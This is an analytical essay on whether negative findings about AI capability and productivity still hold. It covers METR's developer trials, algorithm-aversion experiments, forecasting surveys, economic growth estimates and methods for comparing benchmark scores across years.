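METR's first trial ran from February to June 2025 and produced one of the most quoted negative findings about AI at work. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI on. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). According to Fortune, the developers had expected AI to speed them up.

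METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It had 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, and covered more than 800 tasks. The results, which METR (2026) published in February, pointed the other way:

| Group | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Returning developers, late 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
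| New developers, late 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both later intervals include no effect, so the second trial does not by itself establish a speed-up. The change between trials looks more convincing. If the first two rows were independent, they would differ by about 2.3 standard errors, which is unlikely by chance. But the returning developers also contributed to the first result, and they were not a random selection from the original group.

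METR considers the data unreliable mainly because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. More developers than before refused to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably added to the refusals. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they did not submit some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

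For example, a developer might have nine tasks that take 10 hours each with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours without AI and two hours with it. AI would cut the total from 110 hours to 92, a saving of 16%. If the developer withholds the last task from the trial, the measured saving would be zero.

METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low. The effects of other problems are harder to judge. Developers who ran several AI agents at once struggled to say how long each task had taken, and some produced work of different quality with and without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

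*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an outside analysis, tries to correct for the missing developers and tasks and estimates a speed-up of about 20%. Its author chose assumptions that favour a large effect and says the figure is not a best guess. The analysis is mainly useful for testing how far plausible corrections move the result.

METR believes that AI was probably helping developers more by early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. That seems right. The 19% slowdown no longer reasonably describes the effect of current tools, but the second trial doesn't provide a number to replace it. The second trial also paid less and used mostly new developers, so the AI wasn't the only thing that changed.

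Other designs would fix some of these problems but create new ones. If METR gave every developer the same tasks, developers couldn't withhold any, but the tasks would be less like their ordinary work. METR could instead assign each developer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it, but even more people might then refuse to take part, and the trial would be worse at detecting an effect. Shorter trials with higher pay would probably reduce refusals most.

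### Work that is hard to mark

The failures in METR's November 2026 tests are more recent. METR found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, Newsroom America reports. METR had used a similar task in September, when its pre-release tests of Claude Opus 5.5 included a dataset of rated conceptual arguments as one of five tasks (METR, 2026), though this may not be the dataset behind the November result.

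These findings still stand, plausibly because reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, as it often can in mathematics and programming. It is harder to use when success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm. Slower progress on judgment is therefore unsurprising, but the weakness isn't necessarily permanent.

Pass-or-fail marking can also hide progress. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes how successive models can propose better and better experiments that are all still too poor to use. If usable work needs 80 points out of 100 and three generations score 20, 45 and 70, all three fail, and the record shows no improvement. METR's evaluation-design results may be an example. Its "borderline above the bar" rating for newer models is compatible with the staff's verdict if the bar is lower than what the staff would want to use, but Newsroom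 America's summary doesn't explain how the rating and the verdict relate.

A continuous score avoids some of this. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They began with code that volunteers had already improved many times, and each run had a budget of up to $10,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make gains, but METR found that these were noise. The newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%.

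Newer AI agents did improve this code, contrary to the earlier claim that they could not, but the gains were small. METR estimates that human experts cost about $2,500 for each 1% improvement, although it calls that figure very uncertain. At that rate, even the best model was better value than a human expert only for budgets up to about $3,300.

Averages can hide the same kind of unevenness. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the success rate of the company's agents on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The rate varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models. A claim that agents can't do research tasks on their own would be wrong about monitoring training runs but still mostly right about writing that code.

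A randomised biology trial with 153 participants, published in 2026, found no significant benefit from access to AI models from mid-2025. Any citation of this result should include the date of the models. A repeat with newer models could run into METR's problem if participants no longer want to work without AI.

### What share of negative findings has been reversed?

The cases above can't show how often negative findings are overturned, because they are not a random sample. Researchers are more likely to repeat a famous test, or one they expect a new model to pass, and a reversal attracts more attention than another failure. Tests that a program can mark are also the easiest to repeat, and they cover the kind of work on which models have improved fastest. A list of well-known reversals will therefore probably overstate the rate.

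A fair estimate of the share of negative findings that have been reversed would need a list of all those published in some period, a random sample from that list, and a new test of each sampled finding on current models. If 60 of 100 sampled findings were reversed, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 50% to 70%, which would be precise enough to show whether reversal was the usual outcome. Trials with human participants would be expensive to include, but leaving them out would again bias the sample towards puzzles and code. Without such a study, the share of reversed findings is unknown.

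## Whether people expect AI systems to improve

When nobody has repeated a negative finding, readers have to decide for themselves whether it still holds. Their answer depends partly on what they expect of AI in general, and three different expectations are easy to confuse:

- that a particular system learns from its own mistakes
- that later systems will be better than today's
- that progress will come at a certain speed

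A person can hold any of these expectations without the others. Correcting a language model such as GPT-5 does not retrain it, so a user who expects it to repeat the mistake next week may well be right, but its successor may not make the same mistake. Someone who is sure that later systems will be better may still think the improvement will take decades.

Psychologists have mostly studied beliefs about learning from mistakes. Evidence on the expected speed of progress comes from forecasting surveys.

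### Do people think algorithms learn from their mistakes?

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five experiments with 2,367 participants. Some used application data to predict how well business students had done, and others predicted how US states ranked by number of departing airline passengers. Participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or on a human's, usually their own. The model was more accurate in all five experiments, but people who had seen it make forecasts, and therefore mistakes, were less likely to choose it than people who had not.

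In four of the experiments, participants also compared the model with the human forecaster on a scale from 1 (the model is much better) to 5 (the human is much better). Average ratings were 3.67 to 3.91 for learning from mistakes and 3.63 to 3.85 for getting better with practice, so people gave humans a moderate advantage on both. This was reasonable, because the model was a formula fitted to past data. Dietvorst and colleagues call these comparisons exploratory and did not test whether the ratings explained people's choices.

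People had a low opinion of the model's ability to learn, but not of what it could already do. In the largest experiment, those who had seen no forecasts expected the model to get the exact rank of about 30 of the 50 states, but it got six right.

In *How to overcome algorithm aversion*, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) looked at learning more directly. They ran seven studies with 2,500 people recruited through Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants rated trust and ability to learn on a scale from 1 to 7.

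| Study | Participants | Task | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | Predicting personality or recommending medical treatment | Ability to learn: humans 5.54 and 5.78, algorithms 4.69 and 4.60 |
| 2 | 200 | Evaluating personality | Ability to learn from mistakes: psychologist 5.77, algorithm 4.48 |
| 3 | 400 | Evaluating personality | Trust in the algorithm: 4.48 with a flat record, 5.00 with an improving one |
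| 4 | 300 | Evaluating personality | Share choosing the algorithm over a psychologist: 26.7% with no record, 50.5% with a flat one, 66.3% with an improving one |
| 5A | 400 | Recommending romantic partners | Trust: "traditional analytical algorithm" 4.47, "machine learning algorithm" 5.05, psychologist 5.00 |
| 5B | 200 | Judging the quality of art | Share preferring the algorithm's judgment to their own: 43.6% for an "algorithm", 66.7% for a "machine learning algorithm" |
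| 6 | 800 | Selecting art | Preference for the algorithm over a curator, from 0 to 100: 41.0 with a flat record, 47.7 with an improving one |

Reich and colleagues conclude that consumers avoid algorithms because they assume that algorithms cannot learn from mistakes. But in both studies that measured this belief without giving participants evidence of improvement, algorithms scored above the scale's midpoint of 4, so the average participant thought that algorithms learn, though less well than people do.

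The improving record in Studies 3 and 4 was also ambiguous. It listed 60% correct for the "first 3 months", 70% for the "first 6 months" and 80% for the "first year". If participants read these as running totals, the algorithm must have been right about 90% of the time in the second half of the year. It would then have looked more accurate than the algorithm with a flat 80%, which is a reason to trust it whether or not it can learn. Study 6 avoided this by giving separate figures for each year (55%, 60% and 65%). The effect remained but was less than seven points on a 100-point scale, and people still leaned slightly towards the human curator.

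### When people can see a system improve

Three other research groups tested how people respond to a system that improves or is labeled as learning. This is a different question from whether people expect improvement.

Berger, Adam and colleagues (2020), in *Watch Me Improve*, asked 452 people to imagine running a call centre and to estimate the number of calls on a given day. Participants completed eight practice rounds, then a final round in which accuracy earned a bonus. An adviser, introduced as either an industry expert or prediction software, also gave estimates. The adviser's error stayed between 4.5% and 6.3% throughout practice for some participants and fell from 12% to under 5% for others.

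The researchers measured how far people moved from their own estimate towards the adviser's. People who had not seen the software at work moved 74.6% of the way, those who had watched it improve moved 63.6%, and those who had watched it make errors without improving moved 39.9%. For example, a participant who estimated 5,000 calls when the software estimated 6,000 would end up at about 5,640 if the software had improved and 5,400 if it had not. The improving software had made larger errors on average (6.3% against 5.5%), so people were not simply following the adviser with the better overall record.

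Milczarski, Borkowska and colleagues (2025), in *No Algorithm Aversion in Improving AI*, recruited 905 people in the UK for a pilot and four experiments. Most participants rated from 1 to 10 whether they would recommend a human or an AI system for a job. The candidate's past work was either consistently good or had started worse and improved to the same level.

In the second experiment (195 people), which covered sales, law, logistics and tattoo design, humans led AI by about 0.8 points when performance was constant and 0.1 when it improved. In the fourth (391 people), which covered only tattoo design, the lead shrank from about 1.8 points to 0.6. The reduction was large, but some preference for humans remained, despite the paper's title.

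The first experiment (208 people) used pictures of tattoos and found no significant effect of this kind. Milczarski and colleagues pooled the three experiments and estimated that improvement cut the human lead by 0.79 points. The pooled figure may not mean much, because the interval for the first experiment (from a cut of 0.79 to an increase of 0.12) does not overlap the interval for the fourth (a cut of 0.86 to 1.49). The size of the effect probably depends on the task and how the researchers present it.

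Labelling an algorithm as "learning" may be enough to make people use it more, even without any record of improvement. Chacon, Kausel and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing algorithm aversion*, ran five studies with 1,167 participants, who could earn money by using an algorithm's advice well on a financial or health task. People used algorithms with a "learning" label more than those without one. Once the advice passed a certain level of accuracy, further gains in accuracy also increased the use of labelled algorithms more than that of unlabelled ones.

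### Where the experiments conflict

Experiments have found opposite effects of learning that an algorithm makes mistakes. In Study 4 by Reich and colleagues, telling people that the algorithm was wrong 20% of the time almost doubled the share who chose it. In the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues and Berger and colleagues, watching an algorithm make mistakes made people less willing to use it. One likely reason is that "80% correct" sounds like a recommendation to people who otherwise know nothing about the algorithm's accuracy, whereas participants in the other experiments saw individual forecasts miss. The tasks also differed, since evaluating personality is more subjective than estimating a number of calls.

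Findings also differ on whether people distrust algorithms from the start. Only about a quarter of participants in Study 4 chose an algorithm they knew nothing about. In the call-centre experiment, people gave unfamiliar software slightly more weight than an unfamiliar human expert, though the difference was not significant.

These studies provide little evidence about whether people expect present AI models to improve. Most of the systems were statistical formulas or invented advisers that participants knew from a few lines of description. Milczarski and colleagues did ask about "AI", but the questions in their first experiment defined AI as including the ability to learn and improve, so we can't tell from the answers whether people would have assumed that on their own. Both papers that report direct ratings of learning ability came out before ChatGPT was released in November 2022, and years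 of using chatbots may have changed what people believe.

The experiments also concern only whether a single system improves. Someone who thinks today's chatbot will never learn from a correction might still expect next year's model to be much better, but participants had no chance to say so.

### Why guesses about growth are often too low

Even people who expect improvement may misjudge its speed. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria asked people to extend series of numbers that grew exponentially, and their guesses were far too low. Researchers call this tendency exponential growth bias.

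Suppose the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every year, from one hour in year 0 to two hours in year 1 and four hours in year 2. Someone who extends the latest gain as a straight line will add two hours a year and predict six hours for year 3, when the true figure will be eight.

| Year | Straight-line guess | Doubling series |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 hours | 8 hours |
| 5 | 10 hours | 32 hours |
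| 10 | 20 hours | 1,024 hours |

The guess for the next year is only a little too low, so a person can forecast the near future quite well and still be badly wrong about the next decade. The same bias makes people expect milestones too late. The doubling series reaches 32 hours in year 5, but the straight line doesn't reach it until year 16.

A low guess about future growth is a mistake only if the growth continues. In a laboratory, the experimenter knows the right answer because they made up the series. But nobody knows how long AI's growth will last, so a person who predicts a slowdown may have good reasons rather than a bias.

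### What the public, experts and superforecasters predict

The best evidence on how fast people expect AI to improve is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). It reports a survey, run from 20 April to 11 May 2026, of AI experts, members of the US public and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments. Two questions were about METR's time horizon at 80% success instead of the usual 50%.

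When the survey opened, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3 hours among the public, 3.4 among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On 8 May, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a horizon of 3.1 hours. That was already above the public's median forecast for the end of the year and not far below the other two. The survey was open for three more days, so a few respondents could have seen the new figure before answering.

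All three groups therefore expected the horizon to at least double in about eight months. They disagreed much more about when a model would reach 80% success on eight-hour tasks. The last two columns below show when that would happen if the horizon kept growing as each group expected for 2026, either by adding the same number of hours each month or by doubling at the same rate.

| Group | Forecast for end of 2026 | Forecast year for eight-hour tasks | Year on a straight line | Year with steady doubling |
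|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 | 2029 | 2027 |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2027 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 | 2028 | 2027 |

Every group's date is later than steady doubling would give, as we would expect from exponential growth bias. The superforecasters' date matches the straight line. But the bias can't fully explain the public's date, which is eight years later than a straight line from the public's own forecast for 2026. The two public medians imply a gain of 1.5 hours in the last eight months of 2026, then only about half an hour a year for a decade.

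The public may expect a sharp slowdown, perhaps because 80% success sounds much harder on long tasks than on short ones. It is at least as likely that many people answered the two questions without checking that their answers were consistent. Medians from separate questions also may not describe any one person's view, and people who doubt that AI will ever reach this level would make the median date later.

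The survey also asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median forecast was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. Both groups therefore expect later systems to be much better.

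The panel also rated AI's likely impact on society by 2040, first in the summer of 2025 and again nine months later, on a scale that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters, but only from 7.18 to 7.25 among the public. These ratings measure expected impact rather than expected ability, and a person can expect AI to become far more capable without expecting it to change society much. The public's smaller increase therefore doesn't necessarily mean that they paid little attention to AI's progress over those months.

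Questions about whether AI will be good for people are an even weaker measure of expected progress, since some people may expect harm because they think AI will improve quickly. In the same survey, 42.0% of the public expected AI to have a positive overall effect on the US over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters.

This evidence suggests that the public expects AI to improve rapidly within the year and much more slowly after that, at a pace well below what experts and superforecasters predict. However, the evidence comes from a single American panel, and many of its public members had been especially engaged participants in earlier research. The Forecasting Research Institute reweights the public group to match the US population, but weighting by characteristics such as age or education would not correct for an unusual interest in forecasting.

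To find out whether people expect AI to improve, a poll of the general population could ask whether the chatbot they use now will learn from being corrected, whether the best AI in two years will do something that today's best AI can't, and in what year they expect AI to manage a given task. The task should be specific, such as completing a day's programming work four times out of five, so that researchers can later compare the answers with what happened.

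## Finding the fixed-technology assumption in economic estimates

Economists who estimate what AI will add to growth have to assume how capable later systems will be, and they don't always state the assumption. Many of these estimates start from a list of the tasks people do at work. They can hold AI's ability fixed in three places: which tasks AI can help with, how many of those are worth handing over, and how much AI saves on each one. To find the assumption, a reader has to trace each number to its source and check which models it is based on, because a forecast for the 2030s may depend on models from 2022.

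### Scoring tasks for exposure

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, scored how exposed American jobs are to language models. They started from O*NET, a US database of occupations that lists 19,265 tasks. Human labellers and an early version of GPT-4 then judged whether a language model could at least halve the time a piece of work takes, with no loss of quality. They used three labels:

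- E0 (no exposure): the model would save little time or would lower the quality.
- E1 (direct exposure): the model alone, used through ChatGPT or a similar page, would halve the time.
- E2 (exposure with software): the model alone would not halve the time, but software built on top of it could.

Suppose a report takes four hours to write, and three with a chatbot. If a program that feeds the chatbot the right documents could cut the time to two hours, the task is rated E2. If reaching two hours would require a more capable model, the task is rated E0.

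The labels therefore allow for later software but not later models. The labellers had to picture a model like those in the GPT-3.5 family, but they could imagine any additional software that someone might one day build around it, including image generators. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that their measure will miss changes in the models' potential, and they do not predict when anyone will develop or adopt the software.

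About 15% of tasks were exposed to the model alone. With software, the share was 47% according to the human labellers and 56% according to GPT-4. The share of workers with more than half their tasks exposed rose even more. By the human labels, it went from 3% with the model alone to up to 49% with software and other generative models. So the choice between counting only tasks exposed to the model alone (E1) and adding those exposed with software (E1 plus E2) can matter more than anything else in an estimate that uses these scores. The higher figure could be an overestimate, because it counts programs that nobody had written.

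### Acemoglu's estimate as a multiplication

The best-known low estimate comes from *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu 2025), which the economist Daron Acemoglu circulated in April 2024. The paper uses a version of Hulten's theorem, a result in growth accounting. If AI works by cutting the cost of individual tasks, the theorem implies that total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, rises by roughly the share of tasks affected times the average saving on them.

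| Input | Value | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks exposed | 19.9% | Exposure scores from Eloundou and colleagues |
| Share of those profitable to automate | 23% | A study of computer vision |
| Average cost saving | 14.4% | Experiments with early AI tools for writing and customer support |

The first two numbers multiply to 4.6%, the share of all tasks that Acemoglu expects AI to affect meaningfully within ten years. The saving is 27% of labour costs, or 14.4% of total costs, because labour makes up a little over half of the total. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over the decade, or less than 0.1% a year. The draft's figure was 0.71%, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024).

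All three inputs describe technology that existed when he wrote, but the estimate covers the following ten years. The table below shows how much the estimate changes when the inputs are raised. The 47% is the human labellers' figure for exposure with software, while the 50% and the doubled saving are arbitrary.

| Change | Exposed | Profitable | Saving | Ten-year gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's values | 19.9% | 23% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
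| More tasks exposed | 47% | 23% | 14.4% | 1.6% |
| More of them profitable | 19.9% | 50% | 14.4% | 1.4% |
| Larger saving on each | 19.9% | 23% | 28.8% | 1.3% |
| All three | 47% | 50% | 28.8% | 6.8% |

Acemoglu's conclusion that the effect is modest holds under any one of these changes, since none of them alone raises the gain above 0.2% a year. It does not hold under all three together, and better models could plausibly bring about all three, because they can do more tasks, they need less checking, and a given level of ability tends to get cheaper. An estimate that uses half the true value for each input will come out at one-eighth of the true gain.

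There are two reasons not to read 6.8% as a corrected forecast. The tasks AI takes on later are likely to be harder, so the average saving could fall as the number of tasks rises. Hulten's theorem is also an approximation for small changes, so it becomes less reliable as the inputs grow.

### Acemoglu's reasons and the replies

Acemoglu expects little from harder tasks because they differ from the work in the early experiments, which was easy to learn and had results anyone could judge. In much other work, the right decision depends on context and there is no objective measure of success for a model to learn from. He therefore thinks even 0.66% could be too high. In an article for Fortune (2024), he says physicians could benefit from AI in diagnosis and prescribing, but only with "much more reliable AI models". This is an argument about the pace of progress, and it fits with how much more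 slowly AI has improved at work that is hard to evaluate. Researchers can also test it by measuring reliability again.

*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts Acemoglu's figure with the immense effects many other academic economists predict. Joseph Briggs, an economist at Goldman Sachs, gave a more specific reply in 2024. He expected AI to eventually automate a quarter of all work tasks and to raise US productivity by 9% within a decade. Briggs accepted that many exposed tasks were then too expensive to automate, but argued that the cost of a new technology usually falls. He also counted the new tasks AI would create and the other work displaced workers would move into.

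Replacing Acemoglu's estimate of the share of tasks AI will take over (4.6%) with Briggs's (25%) raises Acemoglu's ten-year gain to 3.6%, still less than half of Briggs's 9%. The rest of the gap has to come from larger savings, new tasks and the reallocation of workers, and a better AI benchmark would not settle how much new tasks and reallocation contribute.

### Letting automation grow

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) drops the fixed share of tasks. It is a simulation that users can run with their own settings, and it works as a loop:

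1. Investment pays for chips, data centres and research.
2. These add to "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms.
3. More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of all tasks, and do each automated task with more "digital workers".
4. Output rises, and part of it goes back into AI.

Users of GATE have to estimate how much effective compute it would take to automate everything, but they don't need to know which tasks AI can do today. Nobody knows how much compute that is, and a lower estimate makes automation arrive sooner in the model. GATE assumes a fixed rule for how AI ability grows instead of a fixed level of ability, so its results are scenarios that depend on that rule.

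GATE also keeps the set of tasks fixed, so it leaves out new kinds of work, as Acemoglu's multiplication does. It doesn't account for shortages of training data or productivity growth that doesn't come from AI. Displaced workers either all move smoothly into the remaining tasks or all leave the labour force. In the basic version, a planner who can foresee the results chooses how much to invest. An optional setting adds uncertainty, which Epoch AI expects to slow investment and automation.

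### Measuring the same work again

Researchers can give successive models the same paid work instead of guessing at their ability. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's test of this kind, which draws on the work of professionals in 44 occupations. The full set has 1,320 tasks, which take an expert seven hours on average. For 220 of them, experts compared a model's work with a professional's without being told which was which.

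When OpenAI released the test in September 2025, the best model was Claude Opus 4.1, whose work was as good as the professional's or better in 47.6% of comparisons. GPT-5 scored 38.8%, as CoinGeek reported, and the older GPT-4o scored 13.7%, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*. OpenAI later reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

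A rise like this can make a task worth handing to a model when it wasn't before. Suppose a professional asks a model to do a seven-hour task, spends an hour checking the result, and does the whole task by hand if it isn't good enough. If the model succeeds 13.7% of the time, the professional spends an average of 1 + 0.863 × 7 = 7.04 hours, so using the model saves nothing. At 38.8%, the average falls to 5.3 hours, a saving of about a quarter. At 83%, it falls to 2.2 hours, a saving of more than two-thirds. An economist who fixed the profitable share and the saving per task based on GPT-4o's performance would have put both at zero for this task.

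The calculation treats GDPval scores as success rates in ordinary work, which is generous to the models. The prompts contain all the context, whereas real jobs often require people to work out what the task is. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse with less context. The test also excludes work that depends on talking to colleagues, proprietary software or extensive unwritten knowledge.

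The Remote Labor Index is a harder test. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025) for the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. It consists of 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video animation and data analysis. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* reports that they represent over 6,000 hours of work, which is about 25 hours each. Its automation rate is the share of projects on which human evaluators judge the AI's work at least as good as the professional's.

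| Results published | System | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | GPT-5 | 1.7% |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1% |
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| Before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |

The October scores come from United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype* and the later ones from The Decoder. Clark (2026) gives the dates in *Import AI 464*. The best score in October is six projects out of 240. With so few projects, the move from 2.5% to 4.17% could be chance, but 16.1% has a 95% interval of roughly 12% to 21%, so the improvement since launch is real. Part of it came from better scaffolding in the July tests rather than from the models, according to the announcement quoted in Human Progress' *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

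Summaries of such results can quickly go out of date. HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* reported that agents succeeded less than 5% of the time and that by mid-2026 the number had "barely moved". That was a fair description of a rise to 4.17%, but it no longer held after the July results.

The same model also scored very differently on the two tests. In autumn 2025, GPT-5 matched or beat professionals in 38.8% of comparisons on GDPval and completed 1.7% of projects on the Remote Labor Index. The Remote Labor Index projects are longer, often involve 3D models or video, and have to meet a paying client's standard. An estimate of the share of work AI can do would be more than 20 times larger if it used the GDPval score instead of the other. Neither score measures that share, because the tasks are not a random sample of the economy.

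### From more code to more software

Even if AI's ability rises as fast as the scores suggest, output may rise more slowly. The best 2026 evidence is on programming. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared developers who adopted an AI tool with similar developers from a year earlier who had not adopted one.

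The study covered three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that edit code while the developer watches; and agents that work alone on an assigned task. Commits (saved sets of changes) rose by 40% with autocomplete alone, by 140% with supervised agents added, and by 180% with all three. The gains shrank at each later stage of the work. Developers who used all three tools wrote about 17 times as many lines of code but worked on only 50% more projects and put out 30% more releases, which are packaged versions users can install.

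Demirer and colleagues explain this by the human work at each stage, such as reviewing code and deciding what to ship. In their model, if AI multiplies the output of one stage by A, the output of the next stage rises by a factor of

[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

θ is how heavily the next stage depends on what it receives, and σ is how easily that input can replace human effort. Their estimate of σ is 0.25, which means the input is a poor substitute for human effort and makes ρ equal to −3. If θ is set to 0.5 for illustration, doubling the amount of code raises the next stage's output by 21%. An unlimited amount of code would raise it by only 26%, because people would still have to review the code. With σ at 1, doubling the code would raise output by 41%, and further increases would keep adding to it.

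This gives Acemoglu's caution some support without assuming that AI stops improving. The tools improved greatly between 2022 and 2026, yet most of the gain in coding still didn't carry through to finished software. But the gain in releases grew from 10% with autocomplete to 30% with all three generations, so an estimate based on the autocomplete years would have been too low by a factor of three.

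Because the study is not a randomised trial, adopters may differ from the developers they were matched with in ways the data don't show. The study also leaves out most software that companies write for their own use, which could have benefited more or less than the software it covers.

Releases also fall short of final output, because somebody still has to use them. On four large app marketplaces, including those of Apple and Google, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total use during the apps' first three months. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them, but the data don't show which explanation is right.

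AI tools could take over part of the reviewing or release work that people now do. These stages are closer to the end of the chain, so there are fewer later stages to limit the gain. In this model, a modest improvement there can add more to finished software than a huge increase in the amount of code. An economic estimate that allows for better models but keeps today's division of labour still holds part of the technology fixed.

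## Putting test scores from different years on one scale

An estimate that accounts for improvement in AI needs a figure for how fast AI is improving. The best raw scores on a benchmark over time are a poor measure of this, because scores have to stay between 0% and 100% and so flatten near the top however fast the models are getting better. When researchers then introduce a harder test, the best models start near the bottom again, and the old and new scores don't form one series.

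### Two tests that stopped working

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. The best Tier 4 score was about 5% in July 2025. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for the model of that name, put the score at 98% in September 2026. The software company Vellum gives the more exact figure of 97.6% from OpenAI's table, along with 87.8% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 73.2% for Claude Opus 5.

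A straight line from 5% to 97.6% over those 14 months rises 6.6 points a month and would pass 100% about 11 days later. The three scores match 40, 36 and 30 correct answers out of 41, which suggests that Astra missed one problem. A far better mathematician could beat it by only that one problem. This is called saturation, when the best systems score so close to a benchmark's ceiling that it no longer separates them. Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI.

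A test also cannot distinguish between models that all score at the bottom of its scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that OpenAI's first GPT model and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 is much more capable.

The problems also changed between the two dates. *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports the corrections, and the 97.6% is a score on the corrected set. The corrections can't explain much of the rise, though. If 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a model that scored 5% on the full set would have scored about 9% on the sound problems alone.

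Faulty questions distorted scores more on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems in which automated tests decide whether a model's fix works. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set, so a model that wrote only correct fixes could still score only around 84%. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises scores. A score of 80% might therefore come from a model that is close to perfect or from one that is repeating answers it has seen.

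### One curve for every test

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the audit of 18,574 papers used to measure how far research lags, is meant to get round saturation. It uses a method that Ho and colleagues developed at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, with DeepMind's funding. They adapted the method from item response theory, which exam boards use to compare students who took different exams.

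The method gives each model an ability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The expected score is then

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. As ability rises above that, the score climbs quickly at first and then levels off towards 100%. The slope controls how quickly it climbs. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of the same difficulty (145.4) but different slopes:

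| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ability 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ability 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ability 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Gain in ability needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 points | about 13 points |

A steep benchmark separates models whose ability is close to its difficulty more sharply than a shallow one does, but it saturates sooner and works over a much narrower range.

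Solving the formula for a model's ability gives C = D + ln(score / (1 − score)) / α. This corrects for the flattening of scores near the top, because a rise from 88% to 98% counts as nearly five times as large a gain in ability as a rise from 50% to 60%.

### A small invented example

Suppose three models have taken two tests, and only the middle model has taken both. All the numbers here are made up.

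| Model | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 50% | not tested |
| Middle | 88% | 12% |
| Late | not tested | 50% |

The early and late models look equally good on raw scores. We can put them on one scale if we set the old test's difficulty at 130 and assume both slopes are 0.1.

1. The early model scored 50% on the old test, so its ability is 130.
2. The middle model scored 88% on the old test. Since ln(0.88 / 0.12) is about 2, its ability is 130 + 2 / 0.1 = 150.
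3. The middle model scored only 12% on the new test, so that test must be 20 points harder than the model is able. Its difficulty is 170.
4. The late model scored 50% on the new test, so its ability is 170.

The late model is therefore 40 points ahead of the early one, although they never took the same test. Giving each model the other's test would check this result. The late model should score about 98% on the old test, and the early model about 2% on the new one.

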